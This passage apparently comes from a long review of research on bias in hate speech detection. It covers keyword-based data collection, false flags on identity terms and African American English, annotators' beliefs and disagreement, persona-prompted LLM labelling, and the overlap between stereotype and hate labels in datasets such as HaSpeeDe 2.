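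Waseem and Hovy saw an advantage in this method, because the same searches also return harmless tweets containing the same words, and a classifier needs these to learn to tell them from racist ones. For example, "Muslims" was one of the most frequent words in the racist tweets, but it also appeared in a tweet arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. Even so, their classifier, which worked with short strings of letters, relied heavily on the names of the religion and its followers. Of the 20 strings that most strongly indicated racism, 19 occur inside "Islam" or "Muslim". They observed that people can't discuss Islam without the words that were most frequent in the racist tweets.

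Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from a much longer list, Hatebase, an online collection of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by most of their labellers, and 76% were called offensive but not hateful.

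Founta and colleagues tried to collect a more typical set of tweets. Seven-eighths of their 80,000 tweets came from a random sample with spam and retweets removed. The other eighth, the "boosted" part, contained tweets with a strongly negative tone and at least one word from Hatebase or a second list of offensive words.

| | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson and colleagues | Founta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
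| Source of the tweets | 17 search terms, several tied to one group or topic | Tweets containing any Hatebase term | 87.5% random, 12.5% negative in tone with an offensive word |
| Tweets labelled | 16,914 | 24,802 | 80,000 |
| Labels | 20% sexist, 12% racist | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive | 7.5% of judgments hateful, 11% abusive |

The third dataset still depends on word lists, although part of it was sampled at random. According to the published figures, the boosted eighth supplied roughly 60% of the "abusive" and "hateful" labels. Most of the harmless examples therefore come from ordinary Twitter, while most of the abusive ones are tweets that passed a filter requiring an offensive word. A classifier can separate the two fairly well by looking for the words in the filter.

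These collections are typical of the period. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examined five English Twitter datasets, all of which used search terms or a word list to collect at least part of their tweets. Classifiers trained on each dataset flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, which reflects how the tweets were labelled as well as how they were collected.

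### Football, Hollywood and a handful of users

Keyword searches affect which topics and authors enter a dataset, as well as which words. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six datasets and, for two of them, identified the words most strongly associated with abuse. In the dataset of Founta and colleagues, which was sampled mostly at random, the top ten were swear words, insults and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which was collected by keyword, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the searches had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators.

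They then trained a classifier on the keyword dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were. Almost all the training tweets that contained "football" were abusive, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. "Football" isn't an identity term, but the same thing had happened with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

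In a third dataset, which Warner and Hirschberg published in 2012, the word "Jew" appeared 256 times, and almost 80% of these mentions were in abusive posts. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also among the dataset's most predictive words, because antisemitic posts accused Jews of controlling the American media. Stereotypes can thus link words that name no group to hate. In a fourth dataset, collected from Facebook pages on contentious topics, even common Arabic first names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

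The people who wrote the posts were just as unrepresentative. In the keyword dataset, 99% of the racist tweets came from one account, and more than 70% of the sexist ones came from two. A classifier could do well by recognising three people's writing styles and topics. Two research teams had reported success with classifiers that used information about a tweet's author, but both had tested them only on this dataset.

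A classifier that relies on these shortcuts can still score well on test data from the same collection, because the shortcuts work there too. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words such as "football" from the keyword dataset, a classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. F1 combines precision with the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches. The scores here are averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes and range from 0 to 100.

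A harder test is to train a classifier on one dataset and run it on another.

| Training data | Collection method | F1 on the same dataset | Best F1 on another dataset | Worst F1 on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random, boosted | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Random, boosted | 87.3 | 84.7 | 61.3 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | Random, boosted | 83.3 | 73.3 | 60.2 |
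| Waseem (Twitter) | Keyword or topic | 80.5 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | Keyword or topic | 71.8 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Keyword or topic | 70.4 | 69.3 | 55.7 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost more than 18 points on every other dataset. Those trained on the Wikipedia comments or on Founta and colleagues' tweets did almost as well on each other's data as on their own, despite the difference in platform, but did badly on the keyword datasets. The Facebook dataset is a partial exception, since training on it gave nearly the same score on the Wikipedia comments.

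Some of these drops may have causes other than sampling. Wiegand and colleagues merged all the labels into "abuse" and "no abuse", but each team had defined abuse differently, and a classifier trained under one definition will make errors under another. The datasets also come from different sites. Razo and Kübler therefore repeated the comparison within one source at a time, first the Wikipedia comments and then a much larger collection of comments from news sites. They drew some samples at random and others by searching for topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism".

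Sampling with topic words raised the share of abusive comments from 8.1% to 9.3% in the news comments but lowered it from 9.5% to 6.2% in the Wikipedia comments. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. Abuse was harder to detect in both topic samples, with F1 for the abusive class falling from 66 to 52 on Wikipedia and from 34 to 29 in the news comments.

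Their result suggests that searching for a neutral word does little harm by itself. They didn't try phrases like "islam terrorism", so those searches could still do harm, and they didn't measure errors for particular identity terms. Searching for "Trump" alone did raise the abusive share of the news comments to 13.6%, so a narrow topic can increase abuse in the data even if the search word is harmless.

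The topic searches also had the benefit of finding more implicit hate, such as stereotypes stated without insults. Wiegand and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the abusive posts in Founta and colleagues' dataset contained an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's and 33% in the Facebook dataset. However, the classifiers may have detected the implicit hate only by recognising the topic. The position paper *Implicitly abusive language* argues that existing datasets make implicit abuse difficult to learn and proposes working on its subtypes one at a time.

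A test set collected by keyword can mislead even teams that never train a classifier. An LLM given a written policy may not have learned anything from tweets collected this way. But if a team measures the LLM's false positive rate only on tweets containing slurs or hostile phrases, the result is a poor estimate of the rate on the ordinary posts that the LLM will mostly classify.

### Hate against one group is poor training for another

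A search list also determines which groups appear in the data as victims. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, most of the racist tweets were about Islam or Judaism. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much a classifier learns about hate in general from hate against one group. They combined four English datasets that record which group each post attacks, and built a separate collection for each of ten groups. They set the ratio of hateful to harmless posts at 30 to 70 in every dataset so that different proportions of hate would not affect the comparison. Then they trained a classifier on each group's collection and tested it on all ten.

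The table shows some of the F1 scores, this time for the hateful class only.

| Trained on hate against | Tested on Black people | Tested on Jews | Tested on LGBTQ+ people | Tested on Muslims and Arabs | Tested on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78 | 33 | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Jews | 21 | 80 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22 | 20 | 72 | 15 | 29 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 39 | 57 | 28 | 77 | 30 |
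| Women | 49 | 45 | 57 | 42 | 70 |

Classifiers that scored above 70 on hate against the group in their training data often scored below 40 on hate against other groups. Classifiers transferred best between similar kinds of group. One trained on hate about race or ethnicity scored 74 on hate about religion but only 42 on hate about gender and sexuality. The social power of the target mattered less. Training on hate against marginalised groups gave a score of 61 on hate against white people, men and Christians, slightly higher than the 58 from training on hate against those groups themselves.

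A possible reason is that each collection had its own typical words, most of them names for the targeted group, including slurs. Others came from stereotypes or history, such as "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, or "oven" and "gas" for Jews. "Bathroom" was typical of hate against LGBTQ+ people. A classifier that had learned one group's words would find few of them in attacks on other groups, and one that had learned the words typical of hate against Jews might score a post about a gas oven as slightly antisemitic.

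Yoder and colleagues didn't test that last possibility. A low F1 score can come from missed attacks, false flags or both, and they did not report the two separately. The collections also differ greatly in size, with about 28,000 training posts for women and 1,800 for men, although they doubt that size explains the pattern. The experiment does show that a classifier can score well overall on a dataset and still be poor at detecting hate against a group that the dataset rarely includes. The experiment covers only English because they found just one dataset in other languages that recorded targets without restricting them in advance.

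### Three uses of a word list

Researchers use lexicons to collect data, to flag text and to measure bias. The same list can be adequate for one of these jobs and bad for another.

The word list used to collect posts determines which posts the classifier is trained on. A word that brings in mostly hostile posts becomes a sign of hate, as "Islam" did. Hateful posts that use none of the listed words may never enter the dataset. Davidson and colleagues (2017) noticed this in their own classifier, which missed a tweet saying that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to live in the United States. They recommended finding training data that is hateful without containing particular keywords.

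When a site uses a word list to flag posts, the listed words cause errors directly. In the Hatebase sample, a rule that flagged every tweet with a listed term as hate speech would have been wrong about 95% of the time. The same rule would have been right about 81% of the time if it had labeled those tweets offensive, so the list is much better at finding offensive tweets than hateful ones. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) includes one tweet that blames immigrants for harming society without using any insult, and another that contains slurs but only gives a personal account. A list of slurs would miss the first and wrongly flag the second. Developers have also used word lists to filter the text they train language models on.

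To measure a classifier's error rates on posts about a group, researchers use a word list to find the posts. If the list leaves out a word, they don't measure how the classifier treats posts containing it. If a listed word has several meanings, the search also returns unrelated posts. "Black" is a colour as well as a racial term, so the 11% toxic rate for "black" in the Wikipedia comments includes any comments about black cars or black ink. The rate for comments about Black people could be considerably higher. Unrelated comments could also hide a real bias in an audit that searched for "black".

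Lists of abusive words cause similar problems. Wiegand and colleagues used one to estimate how much of the abuse in each dataset was explicit. They had expanded it from a smaller list that marked 551 words as abusive. When Razo and Kübler asked three native speakers to check the smaller list, the speakers disagreed with its labels for 269 words, including "aloof" and "gossip", and ended up with only 151 abusive words. Using a list with so many mild words will tend to overstate how much abuse is explicit.

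### Hatebase, HurtLex and TIDAL

Hatebase contains words that are rarely hateful. When Davidson and colleagues (2017) used it to collect tweets, the list included "Charlie" and "bird", which brought in many innocuous tweets. Their classifier handled most of these correctly, but the harmless tweets it flagged tended to mention race, sexuality or other characteristics that hate speech attacks. One was by a gay man pleased that an openly queer actor had got the lead role in a major film. Every tweet in the sample contained a Hatebase term, so this one was probably collected because it included "queer" or "gay". Davidson and colleagues advised anyone who must use a lexicon to choose a smaller, more precise one, and published a shortened version of Hatebase.

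HurtLex began as a list of more than 1,000 Italian "words to hurt", which the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. Bassignana, Basile and Patti extended it to 53 languages in *Hurtlex*, using a multilingual dictionary database. The list has 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, animals, crimes and words related to homosexuality.

Many of the words have several senses, and a translation is useful only if it starts from the right one. The Italian *finocchio* can mean a station on the Rome metro, the vegetable fennel or, offensively, a gay man. Bassignana and colleagues checked the senses by hand and discarded those unconnected with any offensive use. They published a strict version of HurtLex, with offensive senses only, and a more inclusive version that also covers words with negative associations or insulting figurative uses. These distinctions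 were hard to draw, and two experts agreed on only 61% of the items.

Even a word with clearly negative associations may be a poor sign of hate. When Bassignana and colleagues checked HurtLex against about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and ethnic minorities, they found that words for terrorism, thieves and stealing became less common as the tweets became more hateful, aggressive or offensive. The word *zingaro* ("gypsy") was most common in tweets between the two extremes. They suggested that this pattern is typical of apparently neutral words that people sometimes use as insults.

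The Greek version contained a lot of noise. Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, started with 3,114 entries and removed foreign words, grammatical errors, meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and words that no annotator found offensive, such as the Greek for "mozzarella". Four annotators agreed that 737 terms were offensive, 289 of them only in certain contexts.

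This cleaning did not remove ordinary names for groups. Stamou and colleagues give the Greek words for "Jew", "gypsy", "homosexual" and "lesbian" as examples in their categories of offensive terms, though they note that some of the words for sexuality are official terms. They reason that speakers use these words to attach negative stereotypes to people. That may be true of Greek usage, but a program that ignored context would flag any sentence in which a woman called herself a lesbian. The team also reports that all its members were women and none belonged to a marginalised group, so the people these words name had little input into the list.

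TIDAL, a Google list described in *TIDE* (2023), instead contains identity terms, most of them neutral, which researchers use to find text that mentions a group. It has 15,123 English entries, compared with 51 in the earlier Jigsaw list, but the total overstates its breadth. About 10,000 entries combine an identity term with a word for a person. Race, nationality and ethnicity account for 13,762 entries, sexuality and gender for 1,046, and religion for 355.

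TIDAL records different senses of a word, such as "black" as a colour and as a race. A program still has to work out which sense a sentence uses, and *TIDE* compared several ways of doing this on comments that people had labelled. The crudest method matches a term even inside another word, so it can find "Asian" in "Caucasian". For race, nationality and ethnicity, it produced 24,665 false matches. Matching only whole words reduced this to 4,523.

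Another version also matched dictionary forms, which gave 4,079 false matches. Checking whether the term described a person reduced these to 2,764 but raised the number of missed mentions from 32 to 586. An auditor therefore has to choose between more false matches, such as "black" in "black car", and more missed mentions of people.

Although TIDAL's list is long, it covers only three kinds of identity and does not include disability or age. It also omits phrases that imply a group without naming it, such as "same-sex marriage", associated words like "temple", and stereotypes like "kinky hair". As the "Hollywood" example shows, a classifier can learn to treat such words as signs of hate too, and a test based only on identity terms would not detect this.

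### Whether the association is real

A defender of these classifiers could say that the link they learned between identity terms and hate is real, and that ignoring it would discard evidence. People do use "gay" as an insult, and most of the Wikipedia comments that contained it were toxic. Some groups also attract more hate than others on real sites, so even a random sample would link their names to hate to some extent.

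But the 58% describes one collection of comments and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a forum for gay film fans uses the Jigsaw model, and only 20 of its 1,000 comments containing "gay" are toxic. If the word alone pushes comments over the threshold, the model flags all 1,000, and 980 of the flags are wrong. The same rule would have been right 58% of the time on the training comments. The training data is likely to be least representative of the places where people use an identity term most often and most harmlessly. Associations also go out of date, as the one with "MKR" presumably did once people stopped tweeting about that cooking show.

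Even on the original site, the rate doesn't justify flagging an individual sentence. About 42% of the comments with "gay" there were harmless, and a classifier is supposed to tell them apart from the rest. An identity term can properly contribute to a judgment about hate speech because it shows whom a sentence is about. "I hate all gay people" is hate speech because of its target, unlike "I hate all Mondays". But the hostility has to come from the other words or from the context, and "I am a gay man" contains no hostility.

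## Experiments on the people who label the data

Counts like the one for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments are only as accurate as the labels they are based on. If annotators mark harmless comments as toxic for mentioning gay people, a classifier trained on their labels will repeat the mistake. Collecting a fairer sample won't help, because the same annotators will mislabel the new comments too. Researchers have to study the annotators to find out whether this happens.

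### Stereotypes about the groups in a post

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tested whether stereotypes influence individual annotators, a finished dataset and classifiers trained on it. They measured stereotypes by warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model.

The research began with 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant rated a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims, Jews, immigrants and liberals, on 8-point scales. The warmth score combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, while the competence score used only the rating of intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. Earlier annotators had disagreed about how to label all of these posts.

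Participants who thought a group more competent labelled more of the posts about it as hate speech, about 3% more for each extra point of competence and 23% more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Warmth had no clear effect. Each extra point of competence was also associated with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. However, the published formula for disagreement counts the people a participant agreed with. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but if the analysis used the formula as printed, higher competence ratings were associated with more disagreement.

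Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that annotators tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent. A classifier trained on their labels would then tend to miss such attacks, but this would not explain why a classifier flags "I am a gay man". The 56 posts had no agreed correct labels, so participants who used the hate label more often may have been either more or less accurate.

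The next study used the whole Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts. The team had no data on these annotators' individual beliefs, so they measured stereotypes in language instead. Their word embeddings represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it on Wikipedia. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words related to competence, and its warmth score used 184 words related to warmth. "Man" had the highest competence score, at 0.22.

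Annotators disagreed less about posts that named groups with higher scores for competence or warmth. The published coefficients imply that a 0.1 increase in the competence score went with about 41% lower odds of disagreement, and the same increase in warmth with about 23% lower odds. A 0.1 increase in competence also went with about 54% lower odds that the majority called a post hateful. The first study found the reverse, with more hate labels for groups seen as competent.

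The study can't distinguish between two explanations for this result. The research assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have learned to look for attacks on marginalised groups. Or Gab may contain more hate against those groups, in which case the labels may be right.

Finally, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, 100 times each, on a random 80% of the posts and tested them on the rest. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups with low warmth and competence scores. For BERT, each extra point of competence went with 20% fewer false positives, and each extra point of warmth with 8% fewer. But no competence score exceeded 0.22, so unless the team rescaled the scores, the actual differences between groups are much smaller. Missed attacks showed no consistent pattern. BERT missed more attacks on groups with low competence scores, while RoBERTa,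 a similar model, missed fewer.

These results link a classifier's errors to stereotypes in Wikipedia's language, but the errors may not have come from the annotators. A widely despised group is likely to have a low warmth score and to be mentioned in many hateful posts, and those mentions alone can cause false flags, as with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. The test also counted an error only when a classifier's output differed from the annotators' majority label, so it could not detect mistakes that the annotators and the classifier shared.

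### Tweets in African American English

The evidence against the labels is stronger for dialect. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all Black Americans use it and other people do too. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 0.95. AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

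Sap and colleagues used software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In the dataset that Davidson and colleagues collected with Hatebase in 2017, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on that dataset flagged 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, meaning English typical of white users. With Founta and colleagues' data, the equivalent figures for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%.

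The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%). Annotators had presumably labelled so many AAE tweets offensive that a classifier could usually match their labels by marking nearly all AAE tweets offensive.

The gap that Davidson and colleagues (2019) found varied in size across five datasets. They used the three large Twitter collections already described, a version of Waseem and Hovy's data relabeled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English.

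| Training data | Label | Share of AAE tweets given the label | Share of white-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, activists' labels | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

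Activists' labels did not remove the gap, so choosing annotators who care about discrimination may not be enough. Only the "racist" label in Waseem and Hovy's data went more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier gave it to fewer than 1% of tweets from either group.

These figures are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which of the tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could come from differences in how often people used particular words, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that shared a word. Most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. For example, among tweets with a racial slur that Black users often use without hostility, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 58% of the AAE tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labeled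 7.4% of the AAE tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful.

Sampling could still explain much of this, since the Hatebase search had returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. To test the annotators themselves, Sap and colleagues (2019) gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers, with five workers in each group judging each tweet. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table shows their answers for the AAE tweets.

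| What the workers knew | Could offend someone: yes | Offends me: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the way people read them must have changed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem comes from annotation rather than the text.

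However, the lower figures aren't necessarily correct. Sap and colleagues point out that workers who think about an author's race may avoid labeling a tweet offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced, and 75% of their workers were white. Some of the tweets were probably offensive in any dialect.

Dialect bias mostly affects people because of how they write, and identity term bias because of what they write about. A text can trigger one without the other. "I saw his ass yesterday" can trigger dialect bias though it names no group, and "I am a gay man" can trigger identity term bias though it is in standard English. A template test in standard English can't detect dialect bias, and adding harmless training sentences with the word "Black" would not teach a classifier to understand African American English (AAE). Reclaimed slurs can involve both biases, because the same word may name a group and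 be ordinary usage in a dialect.

### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators give which labels. They had 641 American crowd workers rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords, with no overlap between the categories. The workers also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a racist beliefs scale that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

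The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A dash means that there was no clear association.

| Annotator's views | Rating anti-Black posts as racist | Rating AAE posts as racist | Rating swearing as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

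Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation for AAE posts. No belief was clearly associated with finding AAE posts offensive, and white and Black annotators didn't differ significantly either. So the strongest result again concerns attacks that annotators fail to flag, and it does little to explain why they flag harmless AAE.

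A follow-up had 173 workers rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post, which is closer to how researchers usually build datasets. Conservative workers rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal workers did. Some of these posts contained vulgar words or slurs, so the difference may partly reflect attitudes to swearing.

Sap and colleagues (2021) also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores, in what they describe as a pilot study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of workers who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and both correlations are weak, so this is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect one group's views more than the other's.

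### Disagreement as error or as information

Annotators often disagree about hate speech. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.46 for HateXplain, a widely used dataset of social media posts. An earlier version of the stereotype study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), gives 0.23 for the Gab corpus. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, though. A version that adjusts for this was 0.67 for the Gab corpus, which means two annotators agreed about five times in six.

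Most teams settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This makes sense if a dissenting label is a mistake, such as a misread post. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time.

There is also a practical argument for a single label, because a site has to decide whether a post stays up. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this approach "prescriptive": annotators set aside their own opinions and apply one written standard. In the "descriptive" alternative, the dataset records what people believe. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation.

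But a majority vote makes labels less accurate when annotators share a misunderstanding. If each of three people has a 30% chance of recognising that an AAE tweet is harmless, their majority will get it right about 22% of the time. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority votes typically favour a Western, white, male perspective and overwrite the experience of smaller groups. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes how a vote can also give opposite labels to two sentences with similar content, even though the individual annotators were consistent.

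Those who see disagreement among annotators as information want to keep every label and record who gave it. A classifier could then predict how different people would judge a post. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) found that knowing annotators' demographics improved such predictions only slightly or not at all. Across four combinations of data and model, the largest gain in AUC was from 64.7 to 66.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and two combinations showed no gain. A possible reason, according to the paper, is the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a pattern that holds for a group on average also holds for the individuals in it.

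Which position is right depends on why the annotators disagree. People who object to any swearing and people who don't may understand a tweet equally well, and a site can settle their disagreement in its policy. But a worker who mistakes AAE for abuse has misunderstood the tweet, and no policy will produce the right label until someone corrects the misunderstanding. Split votes are therefore useful even to a site with a single strict standard, because they show where its annotators may lack knowledge, although they won't reveal a misunderstanding that all the annotators share.

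### LLMs with a borrowed identity

Recruiting annotators from every group is slow and expensive, so some researchers give an LLM a description of a group member, called a persona, and ask it to play that person. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested personas on 1,200 machine-written sentences from ToxiGen, about 200 for each of six groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each sentence with no persona, with the persona of someone from the group the sentence was about (in-group), and with the persona of someone from a majority group (out-group). For sentences about Muslims, for instance, the personas were a Muslim and a Catholic.

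| Target group | Hateful texts missed: in-group | Out-group | No persona | Harmless texts flagged: in-group | Out-group | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| Mexicans | 69.9% | 72.8% | 62.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Muslims | 58.6% | 61.3% | 47.8% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Jews | 60.2% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 17.4% |
| LGBTQ people | 64.9% | 74.5% | 59.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
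| Women | 59.8% | 68.5% | 45.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

In-group personas missed fewer hateful sentences than out-group personas for five groups, and the two tied for Jews. Gajewska and colleagues take this as support for their theory that people recognise attacks on their own group better. However, most of the differences are small, and the gap in false flags for Black people is about one sentence.

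Using a persona at all had the bigger effect. Without one, Gemini missed the fewest hateful sentences and had the highest F1 score for all six groups, but it also flagged more harmless sentences about four of them. This contradicts the paper's statement that results without a persona usually fall between the other two.

Gajewska and colleagues then built more detailed personas. For a post about immigration, for instance, the system looked up nativism and xenophobia on Wikipedia and created Mrs Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small rural town. Gemini's F1 scores with in-group personas rose for five of the six groups, and for four groups they were higher than its scores with no persona. But the out-group persona now did better than the in-group one on sentences about Black people and Mexicans. The straight persona wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people,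 compared with 7% for the LGBTQ persona, although the team had expected in-group personas to flag more.

The added background may have helped more than the identity did, but the experiment had no condition that supplied the background without a persona. It also measured accuracy against labels from ordinary crowd workers, so a high score for the Muslim persona shows agreement with those workers, not with Muslims.

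Other experiments give little reason to think that personas reproduce the views of real people:

- Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, compared personas with real annotators of the same age group and ethnicity. They had to use sentiment and commonsense questions, because HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were. Personas generally brought the models no closer to the matching people. On HateXplain itself, all three models overstated how hateful posts were, with or without a persona.
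- Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, gave five small open models every combination of eight facts about an annotator. One to three facts improved agreement with human toxicity ratings for four of the models, while all eight together were never the best choice. The highest kappa was 0.32, and even that is flattering, since it was the best of 255 combinations.
- Cai and Zafarani added demographics to the prompts of three older models on two datasets. AUC fell in five of the six comparisons.

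A persona can still be useful for checking how easily a model's label changes. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, a post marvelling that white South Africans "look corporate in their swimming costumes". The model labelled it hate speech when given the persona of a person with higher education, offensive with a left-wing persona and normal with a right-wing one. A post whose label changes with the persona is a good candidate for human review. A detailed persona may also lead a model to take account of history or usage that would otherwise not affect its label, much as the note about dialect did for the crowd workers.

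A persona can't show how members of a group would label a post, because the model's labels rest on assumptions about the group, which may themselves be stereotypes. The Black and white annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*, for example, rated posts in AAE much the same, which only asking real people could have revealed. A developer might have assumed that a Black persona should be more tolerant of those posts than a white one.

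## How often hate speech and stereotype labels coincide

A post can repeat a stereotype regardless of what its annotators believe, and it can do so without attacking the group. Some researchers label the same texts for both hate speech and stereotypes, so they can count how often the two occur together. The overlap matters for false flags because a classifier that treats every stereotype as hate speech will flag many posts that rules like Meta's allow.

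### Four combinations

Two yes-or-no labels give four combinations. These examples are mild and mostly invented:

| | Contains a stereotype | Contains no stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "Immigrants are lazy, so throw them all out" | "I can't stand immigrants" |
| Not hateful | "Asian people are good at math" | "My neighbours are immigrants" |

The stereotype about Asian people is flattering, but even an unflattering stereotype can be expressed without attacking anyone. Cignarella and colleagues give the example "Older employees struggle with technology", which insults nobody but might count as discriminatory language under the United Nations definition of hate speech.

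Texts that mention a stereotype to reject it are harder to label. "It's a myth that immigrants are lazy" counts as a stereotype if the label covers any reference to the belief, but not if the writer has to endorse it. The choice of definition could affect many labels in a corpus like *StereoHoax*, whose 17,814 tweets in French, Italian and Spanish come from threads that report or respond to false stories about immigrants breaking the law. Some replies presumably repeat the stereotype to dispute it.

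### What the HaSpeeDe 2 annotators looked for

HaSpeeDe 2 was a 2020 competition in which teams built classifiers for the same Italian texts. The data contain 8,102 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and 500 newspaper headlines about immigrants (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020, *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020*). Every text has one label for hate speech and another for stereotypes about these groups.

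The guidelines come from *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants* (Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues, 2018). A tweet counted as hate speech only if it was aimed at one of the three groups, or at a person for belonging to one, and either spread or justified hatred or violence or tried to dehumanise, delegitimise, hurt or intimidate its target. Offensive language alone did not qualify. The stereotype label covered any explicit or implicit reference to "(mostly untrue) beliefs" about a group. Neither label implied the other, and the guidelines state that a stereotype alone is not enough to make a tweet hate speech.

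The organisers give an example of each combination of labels. A tweet that called for the removal of all Roma camps and "the filth they leave behind" was labelled as both hate speech and a stereotype. A tweet that said "They must be sunk" about migrant rescue ships was labelled only as hate speech. A tweet claiming that official statistics confirmed that migrants come to Italy to sponge off Italians was labelled only as a stereotype. A headline about police seizing a rescue ship received neither label.

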